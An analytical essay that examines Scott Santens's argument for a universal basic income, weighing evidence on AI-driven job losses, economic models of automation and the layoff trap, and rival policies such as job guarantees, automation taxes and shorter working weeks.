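Santens's most dramatic number was an estimate that Amelia, a call-center program built by the company IPsoft, could put 250 million people out of work worldwide. He doesn't say who made the estimate, but he attributes it to a trial in which Amelia handled one call in ten in the first week and six in ten by the end of the second month. A trial on telephone calls is no basis for an estimate that large. The research firm Gartner put the number of call-center agents in the world at about 17 million in 2022, so Amelia would have had to replace all of them and some 230 million people in other jobs.

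Call centers are nevertheless among the clearest cases of decline. Revelio Labs's *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. If Gartner's total was roughly right, that is about 900,000 jobs. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Santens describes this pattern when he is more careful, though he predicted it on a far larger scale. The decline isn't universal. The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) cites the Philippine industry association's figure of about 60,000 workers added in 2025.

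### Missing hires

In 2016, Santens was more right than many of his critics about what machines would be able to do. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software and have answers that are easy to check, and an employee who finished only half of them would soon lose the job. But programming is nonroutine cognitive work, and AI agents now do a good deal of it.

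Employment has changed much less, and the change is concentrated among the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have been tracking it in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Their paper *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations whose tasks are most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first paper, a year earlier, put the gap at 13 percent.

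The 19 percent gap is relative, so it also widens when employment grows in less exposed work, and it does not mean that AI took the jobs of 19 percent of these young people. In the first paper, the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 6 percent since late 2022, while the number of older workers in the same occupations had risen. Employers who can do without beginners may still want experienced workers, though they may lack trained replacements when those workers retire.

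*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) compares hiring across occupations in France. It finds that hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff.

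Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause, such as a weak economy. The American and French comparisons account for a slump that affects all occupations equally, but they account less well for one that hits software and finance hardest. Those industries had hired heavily when interest rates were low.

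The largest number comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios (November 2026) summarizes in *1m+ missing jobs*. They found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, when white-collar hiring might have slowed anyway.

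Unlike Santens's displaced clerk, someone who never gets a first job has no severance pay and often no claim to unemployment insurance, and may stay in school. That fits his complaint that the damage doesn't show up in official figures. But so far more people have work, which doesn't fit a prediction that fewer will. None of these studies settles whether pay is becoming more unequal, which he told readers to watch in 2025.

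### The tasks that machines do badly

Perhaps employment is just slow to respond, and will fall once firms learn to use AI that can do a day's work unaided. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, give the best reason to doubt it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they treat production as a set of essential tasks. If machines make some of these tasks almost free, output still depends on the others, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. For example, a truck that drives itself across Texas is of limited use until someone unloads it.

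The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Cognitive labor accounts for roughly a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive AI in all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple GDP. The estimate therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

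In this model, if even a small share of essential tasks always needs people, the share of income going to owners of capital eventually falls to zero. Machines produce so much that their output becomes cheap, and income goes to the people who do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines can do every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent instead, which is the world Santens fears. If automation continues at its historical pace, the model predicts almost the same economic growth in both cases for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, it predicts that growth will approach 10 percent a year by 2040.

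AI may learn the remaining tasks too, perhaps soon. Santens used the example of Go to argue that experts are bad at predicting when. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard Jones speak, expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. METR's results make early automation more plausible for work on a computer, but the history of driverless trucks makes it less plausible for physical work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

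Even if Jones is right, Santens can answer that the model assumes everyone who leaves an automated task finds work in another one, so it can't show what happens to a 24-year-old who trained as a programmer and now has to become an electrician. Human labor as a whole could stay valuable while many people's skills lose their value. Of the four engines in Santens's 2016 essay, nonroutine manual work is likely to run longest. Much of it pays poorly today, and whether it pays better will depend partly on how many former office workers have to compete for it.

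## Why does he conclude that everyone needs a basic income?

Many policies could provide an income to people who lose a trade to machines while they learn another, but Santens argues that only an unconditional payment to everyone will do. His best-known argument works by elimination. He asks what a society can do once it needs less work, if most people can get money only by working. In the 2017 speech, he sees three answers: stop charging for necessities such as food and housing, guarantee everyone a paid job, or pay everyone an income whether they work or not.

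### Free food and guaranteed jobs

Santens rejects giving people necessities for free because producers use prices to decide what to make and where to send it. Without prices, officials would have to decide how much bread to bake and who gets to live in New York, and he expects this would lead to waste in some places and breadlines in others. He adds that the United States introduced food stamps after trying handouts from trucks, which had kept people out of the shops.

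This is a good argument against making all food and housing free. It is weaker against services that people can't easily overuse, and Santens makes an exception for health care. His September 2026 plan includes Medicare for All, which would give every American public health insurance. This doesn't contradict his speech, which allowed for a mix of the three answers. But if a mix is possible, an answer that fails alone could still be part of the solution.

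Santens objects to a job guarantee because he thinks the work would become pointless as machines improved, like digging holes and filling them in again. He also questions how it would operate, since somebody must decide who gets the easy jobs and which disabled people are fit to work. If the government can fire people, someone else has to hire them, and if it can't, they have little reason to do any work.

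Supporters of public jobs reply that the work leaves people better off afterwards. An article in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that workers in a federal jobs program would learn skills they could later sell to private employers. It also casts doubt on retraining, arguing that AI threatens so many occupations that nobody knows what to train people for. In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), who worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, calls for full employment and objects that Silicon Valley promoted UBI as a way to live with permanent joblessness instead of preventing it.

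The best reply, though, is that plenty of useful work goes undone or unpaid. Santens himself asks whether a job guarantee would pay for all care work and open-source programming, which he considers immensely valuable. If that work is valuable, guaranteed jobs need not be pointless. A basic income would let people do it without an official's approval, which is a real advantage, but it would not recruit and train someone to sit with a dementia patient every night.

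### The garbage collector

Santens argues that people who must take a job to eat lack the bargaining power to hold out for decent pay. A basic income would give them what he calls the right of refusal. In his chapter on the Gordian knot, he uses garbage collection as an example. Suppose a collector earns $30,000 a year and a machine could do the job for the equivalent of $90,000, so the employer hires a person. If everyone then receives a basic income of $12,000, nobody will collect garbage for $30,000, and the employer must offer $100,000 to attract people. The machine is now cheaper, so the job disappears.

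In this example UBI speeds up automation, and Santens welcomes that. He wants society to replace the goal of full employment with "full unemployment," in which machines do as many jobs as possible and people do what matters to them.

The example depends on a $12,000 payment raising the wage that people demand by $70,000, and he doesn't explain why it would. If the wage rose only to $45,000, people would still collect the garbage and would be better paid for it. Santens would presumably be pleased with that too, but no machine would have replaced anyone. In his version, the cost of collecting garbage triples. That may be worth it to spare people a job they hate, but automation that costs more than the labor it replaces can't pay for the rising dividend he also promises.

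A payment too small to live on could hasten the loss of jobs while leaving people dependent on wages. The right to refuse work requires a full basic income, and a partial one might not give people much of that right.

This argument would still apply in an economy with plenty of jobs, though less strongly. When employers are short of workers, as they were in the 1990s, people can turn down a bad job and take another, but they can't turn down paid work altogether.

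### A share of common wealth

Santens's claim that everyone is owed a share of common wealth does not depend on job loss. He writes that no one person could make a pencil, let alone an iPhone, which relies on government-funded research. Land becomes more valuable because of what other people build around it. He concludes that a fraction of all wealth belongs to everyone.

He finds a new example in AI, because companies trained their models on what millions of people had written. Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, the page for a pledge that Santens created, includes the line "We all made AI possible." In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) adds that some employees answered the emails and wrote the reports that trained the system that replaced them, and he thinks they deserve something extra.

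The narrower claim is hard to reconcile with the broader one. If people earn a share by contributing, those who contributed more should receive more, and a Nigerian novelist whose books are in the training data has a better claim than an American who never wrote anything. Santens answers that nobody can measure the contributions, so everyone should get the same amount. That is a reasonable case for some dividend, but it doesn't explain why the dividend should stop at a national border or be large enough to live on.

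He usually suggests a basic income of $12,000 a year. That comes to about $4 trillion for the whole US population, which he describes as 20 percent of a $20 trillion economy. If the economy grew tenfold, the same 20 percent would pay everyone $120,000 a year.

Santens says the net cost of a basic income matters, not the $4 trillion gross cost that critics often cite. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing except administration. For example, if a flat 20 percent tax on all income funded the payment, a person earning $60,000 would break even, one earning $30,000 would gain $6,000, and one earning $120,000 would lose $12,000. The net cost includes only the gains of people who come out ahead.

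Santens is right that the gross figure exaggerates the burden, but it still determines the tax rate, and in this example everybody gives up another 20 cents of each extra dollar they earn. His funding plans also raise less than he needs. In *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, he estimates that a 10 percent value-added tax would raise $1.76 trillion a year, or just over $450 a month for each citizen and green card holder. That is less than half of $12,000 a year, so other taxes would have to supply the rest.

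### The layoff trap

Santens also argues that businesses need customers, and workers without wages can't buy much. In 2017 he cited figures showing that an extra dollar adds $1.21 to the economy when it goes to a low earner, but only 39 cents when it goes to someone on Wall Street. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem mathematically. They conclude that a basic income would not solve it, which annoyed Santens.

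When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all of the savings. The worker then spends less, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Suppose there are *N* equal firms, each paying a wage *w* for a job that a machine could do for *s* less. A laid-off worker recovers a share *η* of the lost income from a new job, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each layoff then costs the firms, taken together,

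ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N*, so it goes ahead whenever *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*. The firms as a group benefit only if *s* is greater than ℓ.

The table shows an invented example with ten firms, a wage of $100 and a saving of $30 for each job automated. It assumes that workers spend all their income on these firms' products (*λ* = 1) and that installing the machines costs nothing extra.

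| Lost income recovered | Lost sales, all firms | Share borne by the automating firm | That firm's gain | Combined result for all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 | $6 | $24 | −$30 |
| 80% | $20 | $2 | $28 | +$10 |

At 40 percent, each firm gains $24 by automating, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten automate one job each, every firm saves $30 and loses $60 in sales. Promising one another to hold back won't help, because each firm gains by breaking the promise. As a group, the firms break even on automating at 70 percent. At 80 percent they come out ahead, although each laid-off worker is still $20 short.

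The result depends on the assumptions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas often set *λ* at 0.5 in their examples. At that value and with 40 percent recovery, lost sales fall to $30 and the firms break even. The basic model also leaves out spending by the firms' owners and has no central bank to cut interest rates when demand falls.

More importantly, the situation Santens warns about, in which machines produce goods that nobody can afford, does not occur in the model. Firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, and prices fall until everything is sold. The lower prices hurt profits but help anyone who still has an income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the losses in money and accept that this understates what consumers gain when AI raises output. They also say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the trap to show up in the data.

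Their remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for harm it causes to others. The tax should equal the lost sales that fall on other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). In the example, this is $54 per job at 40 percent recovery, which is enough to stop the automation. At 80 percent recovery it is $18, and the automation goes ahead.

A flat basic income has no such effect. It adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates, so the firm still compares a $30 saving with a $6 loss. It could make the problem slightly worse, because higher sales may attract new firms, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the damage it does. The paper calls UBI a complement to the tax and limits this finding to the kind of UBI in the model.

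### Would a basic income loosen it?

In the newsletter Forward Future, Santens objected that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had concluded that UBI doesn't affect behavior only because they had defined it as something that can't. They allow severance pay and wage insurance to raise *η*, the share of lost income that people recover. He argues that UBI raises it too, because people with a guaranteed income can retrain, wait for a good job, start a business or refuse low pay.

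He also says that a laid-off worker with a basic income is still a customer. That is true, but it doesn't answer the paper's argument, because the worker was receiving the same payment before the layoff. In the example above, the layoff cuts the worker's income by $60 with or without a basic income. If the basic income is $30, the worker's income falls from $130 to $70 instead of from $100 to $40.

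The argument about behavior could be right, but the effect could also be the opposite. People who retrain may earn less while they do so and more later. Those who use the right of refusal to leave paid work recover less of their lost income, though Santens counts that freedom as a benefit. If workers bargain the wage up from $100 to $120 while the machine still costs $70, the firm's saving from replacing a worker rises from $30 to $50.

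His evidence comes from Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on total employment and increased part-time work. This is good evidence that small payments don't make people quit. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, and a study of total employment doesn't show how much income people recover after losing a job.

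Santens could have made a better reply using his own distinction between gross and net cost. Suppose a 30 percent tax on earnings pays for the $30 basic income. An employed worker earning $100 pays $30, receives $30 and ends up with $100. A laid-off worker pays $12 on the $40 recovered, receives $30 and ends up with $58. The layoff now reduces the worker's income by $42 instead of $60, so UBI does reduce the fall in demand, provided the government keeps paying everyone in full while collecting less tax. But Santens would rather fund UBI from land, financial transactions and company shares, and a worker's bill for those taxes doesn't fall much after a layoff.

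### Two plans for taxing automation

In the same article, Santens accepted a tax on automation but rejected the reason given for it. "Automation isn't pollution," he wrote, and he wanted it to proceed as fast as it safely could. He would tax automation because it is a rich source of revenue, and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. He would also require public companies to issue new shares worth about 1.5 percent of their stock each year to a national fund owned by everyone. In another article for the newsletter, he describes a related bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the biggest AI companies.

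By September 2026 he was comparing the damage from automation to pollution. He now called the revenue from a Pigouvian tax a "side effect" and said the tax was meant to change what companies do. Under this plan, a firm that automates can avoid the tax by sharing the gains in one of three ways: a four-day week at full pay, lower prices for customers, or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers it replaces.

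The plans share a purpose. The September plan still lets a firm automate as long as it passes on the gains, which fits Santens's earlier remark that he cares about who automation is for, not how fast it goes. But a firm that must give away its savings has less reason to automate, so the tax would slow some of the automation he wanted to speed up. The tax would also raise less money as more firms chose to share their gains, so he would need his other taxes to fund a dividend.

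The Displacement Dividend departs further from UBI than he acknowledges. It goes only to people who have lost their jobs, so in the model it raises *η* directly, which a flat UBI does not. In this case, at least, a conditional payment works better than an unconditional one.

### Other answers to a shortage of work

Santens's three options also don't include a four-day week. The economist Dean Baker thinks this is the obvious answer to anyone who expects AI to take all the jobs. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) argues that even an enormous rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because a country can shorten the working week and year. If output per hour rises by 25 percent, the same staff can produce in four days what used to take five.

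The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt doubts that this would happen by itself. She argues that competition pushes firms to turn higher productivity into more output rather than more leisure. A company that sends everyone home on Thursday evening can lose business to one that doesn't. The objection applies to Santens's premise as much as to Baker's solution, since an economy that keeps using its gains to produce more may still need plenty of labor. It is a weaker objection to UBI as a policy, because governments can still set common rules, as the United States did when it established the 40-hour week by law, and a basic income would let individuals cut their own hours without waiting for their employer to offer it.

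In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Matt Bruenig (2026) challenges the claim that automation calls for a new kind of policy. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or otherwise out of work. Countries already support such people with pensions, unemployment benefits, free schooling and public health care. Bruenig argues of these programs that "productive technologies make them easier to implement, not harder." On this view, a society in which machines did half the work could expand its existing programs.

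Santens answers that those programs were built for steady careers with an occasional interruption. Someone who drives for Uber between other jobs may have to prove eligibility repeatedly, and may turn down work for fear of losing benefits. This is a fair criticism of means-tested programs, but less so of child allowances or state pensions, which can be generous without an income test. It also depends on his claim that jobs are getting worse, not his claim that they are disappearing. If millions of people were permanently out of work, an unemployment benefit with no time limit could reach them. Unconditional payments help most clearly when people move in and out of work every few weeks, but contract work has not spread as he expected.

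The choice also depends on what else people want from a policy. In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven ways of managing the disruption from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They judge each by its effects on people's agency and welfare, how well it would last in different futures, and whether governments could carry it out. Santens skips most of this in his argument by elimination. He raises one or two objections to each of three options and chooses the one with the fewest objections, whether automation turns out to be mild or total.

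A Google DeepMind paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated evaluation to compare 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a world with almost no human labor. It favors introducing measures in phases, with a negative income tax at the center. Under that tax, the government tops up low incomes and reduces the payment as earnings rise. Santens says a basic income can cost the same and, with suitable taxes, leave everyone with the same income at the end of the year. The main difference is when the money arrives. A basic income comes every month whatever people earn, while a negative income tax has to be adjusted to their earnings, so someone whose hours change every week may have to pay the rent before the adjustment comes through.
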